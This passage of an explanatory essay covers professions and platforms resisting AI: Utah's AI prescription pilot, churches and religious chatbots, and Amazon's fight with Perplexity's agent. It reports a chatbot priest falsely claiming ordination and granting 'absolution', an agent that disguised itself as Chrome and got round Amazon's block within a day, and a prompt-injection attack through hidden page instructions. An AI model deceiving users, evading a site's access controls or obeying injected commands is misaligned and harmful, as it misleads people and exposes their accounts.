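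The national associations took the same position as the radiologists. The American Medical Association warned that prescription renewals "aren't routine checkboxes" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, accepted AI that supports clinicians but urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals.

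Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, told Perrone that such pushback comes mainly from economic fears. Doctors could lose income, because although many receive no separate fee for approving a refill, they are paid for the visit at which they might have renewed the prescription. Doctronic keeps the savings from its AI, so Utah doctors outside the company get no B(q) to offset lost visits, and under the model they would oppose the AI from the beginning.

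But money cannot be the whole explanation, because Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group with no medical fees at stake, also supported suspension. The board's chair, Alan Smith, warned that the list included blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit. The American College of Physicians named independent studies in varied real-world settings as evidence that might change its mind. But it also asked for "appropriate physician oversight", which, depending on what counts as appropriate, could keep the work with doctors whatever the studies found.

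The results so far support neither side strongly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data that journalists obtained from the state. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count, at most two of the nine drug classes can have reached the target of 250. Doctronic says its AI agreed with human doctors 97 percent of the time and no patient suffered harm. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That is more than 2 percent even if physicians reviewed every completed renewal.

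Such a rate means little unless we know how often physicians would object to each other's renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, offers a partial comparison. It reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the AI tended to be overcautious. But average agreement doesn't rule out a rare, dangerous mistake, and 600 renewals are too few to find one that occurs once in several thousand.

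A more basic problem is that the AI may not have access to patients' medical records. Some drugs on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, are safe only with regular blood tests. Researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they found nothing in the public documents showing that the system could read test results or doctors' notes. A rule that sends abnormal results to a doctor is useless if the AI never receives the results. The state has since reported better requirements for access to health records and has removed several drugs from the list.

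In October Utah added pilots for acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, also joined the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Health systems like these employ doctors and could keep the savings from AI, so they have less reason to oppose it than independent doctors do.

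On 24 November the state published a draft law for the 2027 legislative session, which does not yet have a bill number. It defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician's evaluation of a specific output for a specific patient, before the output reaches the patient and with the power to reject it. Nonalgorithmic lists five practices that would not count:

- checking only a sample of outputs
- checking an output after the patient has received it
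- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it
- giving a clinician more outputs than anyone could properly judge, or not enough time or information to judge them

By this definition, Doctronic's second and third phases involve no meaningful review. The draft would permit them, but only under a temporary agreement with the state like the present one. If an AI acts before a clinician has reviewed its decision, patients could sue whoever controls the system for malpractice, as they could sue a doctor. This would answer one of the physicians' main objections, that nobody is clearly responsible when an automated renewal goes wrong. Clinicians who rely on a mistaken output would have some protection, unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error.

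Congress may make autonomous AI more profitable. In October, Senator Bill Cassidy released a draft bill under which Medicare would test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Comments on the draft were due by 1 December.

### Whether supervision protects patients

Doctors supervised other people's work long before they supervised AI. Since 2001, US governors have been able to opt their states out of a Medicare rule requiring physicians to supervise nurse anaesthetists. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) examined Medicare records for the first 14 states to opt out and found no evidence that deaths or complications had risen. But the nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study, and hospitals may have continued to give the riskiest patients to physicians. An older study of surgery in Pennsylvania found about 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 patients when no anaesthesiologist directed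 the care, but it could not fully separate the effect of supervision from differences between hospitals.

Fooken and colleagues cite research finding that looser rules for nurse practitioners, who diagnose and prescribe, lowered prices and increased routine care, though another study found no change in the number of patients nurse practitioners saw. The results for emergency care are worse. The economists David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied US veterans' hospitals that let nurse practitioners treat emergency patients without a physician. Whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a physician depended largely on who was on duty, so the two groups of patients were similar. Nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11 percent longer than physicians' patients and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions within a month. Many nurse practitioners nevertheless outperformed individual physicians.

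A physician's involvement thus seems to matter more before a patient has a diagnosis. Most prescription renewals are closer to routine care, but someone has to recognise the occasional exceptions.

The best trial of partly replacing doctors with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, called MASAI, AI rated every scan's risk, and only one radiologist read those with lower ratings. A 2023 analysis of 80,000 women found that this cut radiologists' reading by 44 percent, and that screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other. The final results, in January 2026, counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Using one radiologist instead of two for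 lower-risk scans therefore did no visible harm, but a radiologist still read every scan.

Adding a doctor to an AI system does not always improve on the AI alone. In a 2024 trial, 50 US physicians diagnosed written cases with or without help from the chatbot GPT-4. They scored 76 percent with it and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92 percent. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found in an experiment that radiologists who saw an AI program's predictions did no better on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight. Agarwal's team recommended giving most cases to either the AI or a radiologist, rather than both. Requiring a doctor to check every output could therefore add cost and make some diagnoses worse.

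In written cases, however, someone has already collected the relevant facts, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Oxford researchers gave nearly 1,300 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and where to seek help. The chatbots identified the relevant conditions in about 95 percent of the scenarios when they received the full text. People who described the scenarios to the chatbots in their own words identified the relevant conditions less than 35 percent of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. Chatbot users often left out important details or misunderstood the answers. The chatbots in both studies are now several generations old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Retinal screening mostly avoids this difficulty because its information comes from a camera, but a patient renewing a blood thinner has to know to mention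 a new stomach pain.

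## Churches and AI that gives religious guidance

Catholic doctrine holds that only a priest can give absolution, the forgiveness granted in confession. Even if a chatbot recited the words perfectly, the Church would not count it as absolution. A correct diagnosis, by contrast, is worth the same to a patient whether a doctor or a program makes it.

### Advice and sacraments

AI can do much of what clergy do. It can explain scripture and religious law, advise people about marriage, guilt or grief, and write sermons. Someone who is embarrassed to ask a priest can ask a chatbot at any hour.

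Catholics believe that God acts through rites called sacraments. The Church reserves several of them to ordained men, including confession and the consecration of bread and wine at Mass. A Catholic who wants absolution cares who gives it, unlike savers, who were willing to get their interest from a money market fund instead of a bank.

The Catholic Church requires people to confess to a priest in person, a rule it did not create to keep machines out. A Vatican office wrote in 2002 that "there are no sacraments on the Internet", and priests may not hear confessions by phone or video.

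The rule that only a priest can grant absolution protects the clergy only while people believe the doctrine behind it. The printing press spread Luther's idea that forgiveness came through faith and that people did not need a priest to obtain it. Chatbots could also reduce demand for sacraments, without supplying any, if people who learn their religion from chatbots come to care less about confession.

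### What the Vatican permits and asks for

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI written by two Vatican departments and approved by Pope Francis, accepts AI that helps people understand difficult ideas or find sound sources in their search for truth. It objects to presenting AI as a person, because AI can imitate empathy but cannot feel it. It also warns that people who look to AI for meaning may make it a substitute for God, which the note calls idolatry.

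The note's requests to governments concern other matters. It calls for careful regulation of AI-generated falsehoods and public oversight of surveillance, and repeats Francis's call to ban weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

In May 2026 Francis's successor, Leo XIV, published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, and devoted it to AI. In *Magnifica humanitas* he holds people responsible for guiding AI and, where necessary, refusing some of its uses. He also treats access to the benefits of innovation, including medical care and knowledge, as a matter of justice. He drew on the encyclical in a speech to AI experts on 30 October, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026). He opposed legal personhood for AI systems because anyone they harmed would then have to deal with an entity "without a face" instead of a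 responsible human. He wanted people to keep effective control of decisions about life, liberty and the use of force. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva that November to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, and called for international institutions with shared standards and independent oversight. None of the speech's five main points concerned religious chatbots.

Leo gave his most direct advice on religious work in February, at a *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome* (2026), where he invited priests to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence" (a homily is the sermon at Mass). He argued that the mind, like a muscle, weakens without exercise, and that parishioners want to see the priest's own faith, which AI cannot share.

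Leo advised priests against using AI but did not ban it, and *Antiqua et nova* lets ordinary believers use it to learn. The lawyers and radiologists took the opposite approach and wanted to keep AI in the professional's hands. Leo's advice may still help the Church keep its position, because a priest who reads out a chatbot's sermon gives parishioners a reason to stay at home and ask the chatbot themselves.

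Catholics have also built their own AI tools. Magisterium AI answers questions about Church teaching, and a pontifical institute in Rome hosted a forum on using AI to spread the faith, according to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot*. The Church was similarly an early customer of the printers.

### Father Justin

Catholic Answers, a California-based organisation that Catholic News Agency describes as lay-run, explains and defends Catholic teaching. On 23 April 2024 it released "Father Justin", a chatbot in the form of a priest with a clerical collar. The organisation's IT director, Chris Costello, said the character was meant to seem "authoritative yet approachable", as America (2024) reported. Costello was confident that nobody would mistake it for a human.

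The chatbot's answers caused the trouble. When a woman used the opening words of a Catholic confession, it "absolved" her, according to Deseret News (2024). It told another user that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could perform marriages.

Catholic Answers dropped its AI priest, Father Justin, a day after the launch. Its president, Christopher Check, joked that Father Justin had not been laicised (removed from the priesthood) "because he never was a real priest!" The replacement, named just "Justin", wore a blazer and came with a notice that described it as "a fancy search engine" and directed people with personal struggles to their pastor. Check told OSV News that the organisation was "no less resolved" to use AI (*Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha*).

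Public complaints, many on social media, brought about this change without a lawsuit or a new law. The chatbot was no longer presented as a priest but went on explaining doctrine. New York's legislators later made a similar change when they narrowed their chatbot bill from professional advice to impersonation. The complaints also pointed to a real danger. A believer who took the chatbot's absolution seriously might not go to confession, which is a grave loss by that believer's own standards.

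### The AI Jesus in Lucerne

Four months later, St Peter's Chapel, a Catholic chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, went further than Catholic Answers had, with fewer consequences. It put an AI system that spoke as Jesus inside a confessional. The system began running in late August 2024, and *Deus in machina*, the project page of the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts (HSLU), lists 20 October 2024 as the date it was switched off.

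*Deus in Machina*, by Haslbauer, Reichherzer and colleagues, describes how the booth worked. A visitor closed the door, bells rang, and a bearded face appeared on a screen behind the lattice. Software turned the visitor's speech into text and searched a Catholic Bible for related verses. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a reply based on those verses, and the face spoke it aloud. After a set number of exchanges, the system ended with a prayer or blessing based on what the visitor had said. Written and spoken instructions made clear that this was not confession, and a theologian was often there to talk to visitors afterwards.

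Visitors held about 900 conversations, on subjects from love and loneliness to sexual abuse in the Church. Most visitors were between 40 and 70, and they generally took the conversations seriously. "They didn't come to make jokes", the chapel's theologian, Marco Schmid, said in ABC News' *Swiss 'AI Jesus' project to bridge digital and the divine*. Schmid told STOL, a news site in northern Italy, that 60 percent of the 290 people who filled in a questionnaire felt religiously or spiritually stimulated.

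That is about 174 people, and the questionnaires cover at most a third of the conversations. People who filled one in may have liked the experience more than those who left without doing so, and some visitors had travelled a long way to see it. An earlier trial of a voice-only version also got favourable answers, but from only 18 people, whom the designers had found through social media and word of mouth.

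Some visitors found the answers shallow. Schmid thought they came too fast, but he also reported that sceptical theologians envied the AI's calm and empathy. People online called the project "blasphemous" and the "work of the devil".

Most people visited the AI Jesus only once, but Haslbauer and colleagues noticed a few who came back several times and seemed to be looking for connection. It may have done part of a pastor's work for them, but two months was too short to learn whether it led them towards a human pastor or away from one. Schmid said the chapel had not set out to save on staff. Parishes and schools asked to borrow the AI Jesus, but he wanted more thought given to it before it was used again.

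### Muftis and fatwas

Sunni Islam has no sacraments or ordained priesthood. A mufti is a scholar who gives fatwas, which are opinions on Islamic law that usually do not bind the person who asked. A mufti's authority comes from learning and from others' recognition of it, as a rabbi's largely does. A program that could draw on the texts and reason well could therefore replace more of a mufti's work than of a priest's.

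Some British Muslims already use chatbots for religious guidance. In Hyphen's *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* (2025), Tawheed Khan, a hospital administrator in Leeds, said that in most cases he would ask ChatGPT so as not to "pester a shaikh or an imam", though nobody had turned him away.

Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, a state body founded in 1895 that issues fatwas, took a firmer line than the Vatican. In January, Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reported its ruling that Muslims may not use AI applications such as ChatGPT to interpret the Quran, because of the risk of conjecture and error. Middle East AI News' *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta bans AI for Quran interpretation* gives the wording, which forbids relying on AI "independently or entirely". This leaves room to use AI alongside a scholar, although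 headlines called the ruling a ban.

Other Muslim authorities have been milder. Singapore's government, in MCCY's *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore* (2026), told parliament that AI gives Muslims easy access to religious information but that relying on it carries risks. Siddiqi (2026), in *Can Muslims Use ChatGPT for Fiqh Questions?*, says Muslims can use it for questions of fiqh, or Islamic jurisprudence, provided they treat it as a research tool and "not as a mufti". Siddiqi, an imam, compares chatbots with books, which also made knowledge available to people who had once learned by listening to a teacher.

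Islamic inheritance law shows that the worry about errors is more than a pretext. The Quran sets fixed shares for many relatives. Suppose a woman leaves $84,000 to her only heirs, her husband and two full sisters. He is due half and the sisters two-thirds between them, which adds up to $98,000. The Sunni schools of law reduce every share proportionally, so the husband gets $36,000 and each sister $24,000. Shia law gives the husband his full half, $42,000, and each sister $21,000. A chatbot that didn't ask which school the family followed could cost an heir thousands of dollars.

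A fatwa body could test chatbots on problems with known answers and publish the scores. Questions about how to live with a difficult parent have no single correct answer, and a scholar's knowledge of the family may matter more for them than knowledge of the texts.

### Protestant pastors and their congregations

Most Protestant churches ordain their clergy, but preaching, teaching and counsel make up much more of a pastor's work than sacraments do. In 2023 a Lutheran church in Bavaria let a chatbot deliver the sermon. The same year the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution that called for any rules on AI to center on human dignity.

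The polling firm Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults about AI in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 34 percent of practising Christians agreed that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's, and 60 percent disagreed.

| | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|
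| Would trust AI with their spiritual growth | 48% | 12% |
| Worry that AI will misinterpret scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry that AI will act as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry that AI will replace pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

The last row fits poorly with the view that pastors are mainly protecting their jobs. Pastors worry more than their congregations about scripture and God, but less about pastors being replaced. Different samples could explain part of the gap, since "practising Christians" need not be Protestants. Barna also reports a margin of error of 2.8 points for the pastors, but even a random sample of 442 would have a margin of about 4.7.

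Fewer practising Christians use AI for spiritual guidance than trust it. Barna found that about a third had asked AI for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month. A similar share wanted their pastor's guidance on AI, but only 12 percent of pastors felt ready to give it. Even so, Barna reports in another summary that 41 percent of pastors use AI to prepare Bible studies.

Barna produced this research with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, and used online quota samples, which may attract people who are comfortable with AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and found that 73 percent of Americans want AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The two results are nearly consistent, since at most 27 percent of Pew's respondents would accept such advice, and 30 percent of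 all adults in Barna's survey trusted AI's advice as much as a pastor's.

### Defending a gate or defending people

If religious bodies were mainly protecting their position, those with the most to lose should object the most. Catholic priests would still administer the sacraments even if chatbots gave perfect advice, while muftis and Protestant pastors would have less of their role left. Dar al-Ifta's ruling and the Vatican's relaxed attitude to chatbots that explain doctrine fit this prediction, but the pastors don't. The evidence is only one survey and a handful of rulings, so the comparison can't settle much.

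The other reading is that the popes mean what they say. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* argues that only a human being can be morally responsible, so handing a grave decision to a machine leaves nobody to answer for it. It says doctors must keep decisions about treatment, and it applies the same principle to soldiers. Pope Leo applied it to border databases that reduce a traveller to a record. The Church runs hospitals and schools, so it has some stake in those fields, but it has no gatekeeping role at borders or in war. This suggests that it holds the principle sincerely, though it may also benefit from it.

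Some evidence also suggests that chatbots handle religion badly. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), three studies from a group of universities found that AI systems tend to leave faith out of answers to personal questions and, when people ask about conversion, steer them towards some religions and away from others. *Religiöse Chatbots boomen* also raises the objection that a chatbot has no experience of life and does not contradict people. A good confessor, like the lawyer whom Graciela Dela Torre dismissed, sometimes has to tell people what they don't want to hear.

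Attempts at conversion would help show whether a church objects to religious chatbots because they manipulate people or because they threaten its role as gatekeeper. A church that objects to manipulation should object just as much when a chatbot steers people towards its own faith. It should also accept an outside company's chatbot that discloses that it is a machine, answers accurately and refers people in distress to a human being. Approving only the chatbots it controls, even when others do better by these standards, would suggest that it cares more about keeping its role than about preventing manipulation.

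The absence of any campaign to license religious chatbots is weak evidence that churches don't want licensing, since they may not ask for a rule they could not get. The US Constitution would almost certainly stop a state from licensing religious advice, and the pope no longer has princes to enforce anything like the Index of forbidden books.

Malaysia would be a better place to look, because several of its states already punish people who teach Islam without a permit from the religious authorities. As with the notaries, the test would be whether those authorities gave a permit to any chatbot that passed an examination in Islamic law, or insisted that a licensed scholar approve every answer.

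## Online shops and publishers against AI agents and crawlers

Anyone may open an online shop or news site, so no licence protects the existing ones. Amazon is a gatekeeper because so many people start shopping there, which lets it charge sellers for a place near the top of its search results. Publishers are in a weaker position, but readers used to have to visit an article's page, where the publisher could show them advertisements or sell them a subscription. An AI agent, which carries out tasks such as browsing and buying for a person, can bypass the shop's ranking, and a chatbot that answers questions about the news can bypass the publisher's page.

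### Lost advertising and lost visits

Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, around 10 percent of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). To see what an agent could do to that income, suppose 1,000 people search a shop for headphones. A hundred click on sponsored listings, and sellers pay the shop $1 per click. Eighty buy a $50 pair, and the shop keeps a 15 percent commission.

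| | Advertising | Commission | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People search for themselves | $100 | $600 | $700 |
| Agents search and ignore advertisements | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| Agents also make a quarter of the purchases elsewhere | $0 | $450 | $450 |

These numbers are invented, but the order of the losses is realistic. The shop loses advertising revenue first, and because ads cost it little to provide, profit falls by a larger percentage than revenue. The shop loses sales only if agents also compare prices at other shops.

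A publisher can lose the whole visit when an AI summary answers the reader's question. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when it did not. They clicked on a link inside the summary only 1 percent of the time. The summaries probably did not cause the whole difference, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle.

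### How a site keeps AI out

The simplest method is robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner asks specific crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) to stay away. Amazon added six AI crawlers to its file in August 2025, including those of Meta, Google and Huawei, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). That November it added two from OpenAI, one of which fetches live pages for ChatGPT users. But crawlers can ignore these requests, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out.

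Online shops and publishers can use software that blocks unwanted visitors, recognising them by their network address, behaviour or the name their software sends. They can also require users to create an account and accept terms of service before opening a page. If these barriers fail, they can sue for breach of contract, violation of computer-access law or copyright infringement. US copyright does not cover facts such as prices, so Amazon has relied on contract and computer-access law, while publishers have relied mostly on copyright.

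### What Comet did

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a browser called Comet in July 2025. Comet's Assistant can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. The user asks for a product, and the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. All requests to Amazon come from the user's own computer, not from Perplexity's servers.

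The companies had already clashed over an earlier service. Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), writes in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that in November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which could make returns difficult. It stopped when Amazon objected. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent in customers' accounts, identified as Google's Chrome browser. According to the complaint summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version that got round it within 24 hours.

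Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It argued that Perplexity's Comet browser exposed customers to hackers, hid that an agent was shopping and gave customers a worse experience. Perplexity replied that passwords stayed on the user's device and that people had a right to choose their own assistant. It also claimed that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

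### The rulings

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. The main precedent was a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, which had kept accessing Facebook accounts with their users' permission after Facebook told it to stop.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney applied that precedent and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon customers' accounts and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses if the injunction proved wrong. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the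 injunction while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August, three judges threw out the injunction. They held that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", that the customer was the one who accessed Amazon, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and returning instructions. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, adds that the judges worried that Amazon's reading of the law might make criminals of ordinary people who used agents.

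Amazon's lawyer argued that the customer could not be acting alone, because the shopping stopped if anyone cut the connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* answers that Perplexity could run a smaller model on the customer's computer without that connection, and Amazon would probably be no happier. The article also describes how a company could send a browser commands that the user never asked for. The requests would still come from the user's computer, but the company would be making the decisions. The location of the computer is therefore a poor guide to responsibility. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them.

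They also wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

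A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, as the Chicago Board of Trade found with bucket shops. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, but to use those terms against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them or had wrongfully led customers to break them. Suing the customers would be legally simpler, but it would hurt Amazon's business.

### Muse

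The Ninth Circuit did not require Amazon to let agents use its site. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the terms they had agreed to. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that these details were stored securely and that Muse could use them without seeing them.

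Muse may also have less legal protection than Comet. TechSpot reports that Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, so Amazon could argue that Meta itself is accessing the shop. If a court accepted this argument, people could use an agent on their own laptop but not the same agent in a data centre, even though the danger to their accounts might be no greater.

### Which of Amazon's objections protect customers

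The security objection describes a real danger. A language model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words, so it may obey a command hidden in the page. Nobody has a complete defence against this attack, which is called prompt injection. Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that a Reddit page with hidden instructions could take over the Perplexity account of a user who asked Comet to summarise it. On Amazon, a dishonest seller could hide instructions in a product photo to make agents choose that product, or a thief could use hidden instructions to have goods sent to another address.

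Kaba's letter cited security tests of this kind but named no customer who had lost money. Educated Guesswork also questions whether security alone explains the lawsuit, since ordinary browsers have dangerous flaws too and Amazon does not sue their makers. Prompt injection could still become the larger problem if it is easier than breaking into a browser.

Disclosure would help Amazon protect customers. If Amazon knew an agent had placed an order, it could ask the customer to confirm a new delivery address. Comet's use of Chrome's name is weaker evidence of deceit than it sounds, because the browsers Brave and Vivaldi often do the same to stop sites from treating them worse. But Perplexity also changed its software after Amazon told it to stop, which is hard to explain as a compatibility measure.

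Amazon's terms undermine its argument. They require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that follows these terms therefore cannot log in and buy anything. If Amazon wanted disclosure mainly to prevent fraud, it could admit agents that identified themselves and passed a security test.

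Amazon's complaint about customer experience mostly protects its income. Kaba wrote that Comet might miss the best price and did not offer to add a purchase to an existing delivery. These are real drawbacks, but customers who dislike them can stop using Comet. Amazon also says that agents bypass its personalised recommendations, which appear on the same pages as sellers' paid listings.

Amazon has built its own agents. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Amazon replaced its chatbot Rufus with Alexa for Shopping, which it put in the search bar. Another tool, Buy for Me, buys goods from other retailers inside Amazon's app. In January 2026 small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products this way without asking, and Amazon said they could opt out. Eight months later its spokesperson said that Meta and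 others should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Amazon expects outside agents to get its agreement first, though it listed the small retailers' products without getting theirs.

The conflict may end in an agreement. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* reports that Amazon has signalled it is open to working with outside agents and has advertised a job developing such partnerships. A deal could bring Amazon a fee or a place for its advertisements in the agent's answers. The customer's agent would then have the same conflict of interest as the shop.

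### Copyright and AI training

Publishers and authors have sued AI companies for copying their work to train models. US law permits some copying as fair use, and judges ask mainly whether the new use has a different purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Three rulings in 2025 gave different answers:

- In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had copied legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to build a competing research tool.
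- In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones.
- Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because 13 authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so a jury could have awarded from about $360 million to $72 billion. The payment was for piracy, and a company could avoid a similar claim by buying one copy of each book.

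European courts also disagreed. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in German song lyrics that its models had memorised. A week earlier the High Court in London had rejected most of what remained of Getty Images' case against the image generator Stability AI.

None of these rulings dealt with publishers' main worry, that people will read AI answers instead of visiting their sites. The *New York Times* has sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity partly over such answers. In another case, a New York judge allowed publishers in November 2025 to pursue a claim that the AI company Cohere's summaries copied too much of their articles. But because copyright does not cover facts, a chatbot that briefly reports an article's facts in new words may draw readers away from the publisher without breaking the law.

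### Paying for crawlers and content

Since publishers cannot count on copyright, many try to stop crawlers from fetching their pages. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers on 1 July 2025. It also started testing "pay per crawl", which lets a site set a price per page and block crawlers that don't pay.

Cloudflare supported the change with figures for June 2025. Google's crawler fetched 14 pages for every visitor that Google sent to a site. The ratio was about 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic. Cloudflare sells the blocking service. Its count also misses some visitors who arrive from apps, but that error is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

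Blocking works best against companies that identify their crawlers honestly. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of fetching blocked pages with crawlers disguised as Chrome browsers. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had misidentified requests made on behalf of individual users as crawling.

Large publishers can sell AI companies access instead of blocking them. News Corp signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024 that its own *Wall Street Journal* valued at more than $250 million. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. A small local paper has little chance of such a deal, because an AI company loses little by going without one paper. Pay per crawl could help if enough small sites used it together.

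Unlike Amazon's advertising income, publishers' income pays for the reporting that AI answers draw on. If publishers cannot recover that cost, readers will eventually get worse answers. Accuracy is also a fair concern. In 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from AI assistants about the news and found a significant problem in 45 percent. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, and newer models may do better.

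### Complaints about Google

Publishers cannot easily block Google's crawler, because Google uses it for both ordinary search and the AI summaries above the results. A site that blocks it disappears from search. Publishers have therefore turned to competition law, with the unusual argument that Google, a larger gatekeeper, is using its position to bypass them.

A group of independent publishers complained to the European Commission about Google's AI summaries in mid-2025, and that September Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, sued Google in Washington. The Commission opened a formal investigation in December. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI summaries without leaving search. Google says its summaries send better visitors to websites and encourage people to search more.

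The British proposal would give publishers a real choice over whether Google summarises their work, but if one newspaper withdraws, Google can still summarise its competitors. Publishers would gain much more by withdrawing together, though that might break competition law.

### Agents that identify themselves

A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let AI agents prove who runs them. An agent signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key that the agent's maker has published. In October 2025, Visa announced a system for shopping agents that builds on the standard. A signature would stop impostors but would not prove that an agent is safe from prompt injection.

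Requiring agents only to identify themselves would also make them easier to block. Legislators could also require large shops to admit any agent that identifies itself, passes a published security test and gets the customer's approval before paying. A shop could still refuse an agent for a specific security reason, and its own agents would have to pass the same test. Shops that mainly fear fraud would lose little under this rule, but those that want to protect their advertising would still object.

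The European Union has required something similar of banks for years. Under its second payment services directive, a bank must let licensed outside services see a customer's account or make payments from it if the customer agrees. The services must identify themselves to the bank, which may refuse them only for objective reasons related to fraud or unauthorised access. Some banks complied with slow or awkward connections, so in 2020 the European Banking Authority specified which obstacles were illegal. A shop could also give agents slow or awkward access, so a regulator would need to test the access as well as require it.

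For publishers, the duty would have to distinguish agents from crawlers. An agent that opens an article for a paying subscriber takes only what the subscriber has bought, but a publisher should remain free to charge or refuse a crawler that copies the article to answer thousands of other people. Free pages are harder to cover because an agent can read them for one person without anyone seeing the advertisements, and a small charge per page may be the only way to fund them.

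## Governments and the control of frontier AI

A government can order a company to withdraw an AI model, as the US government did in June 2026, whereas a shop that wants to keep AI out has to block it or sue.

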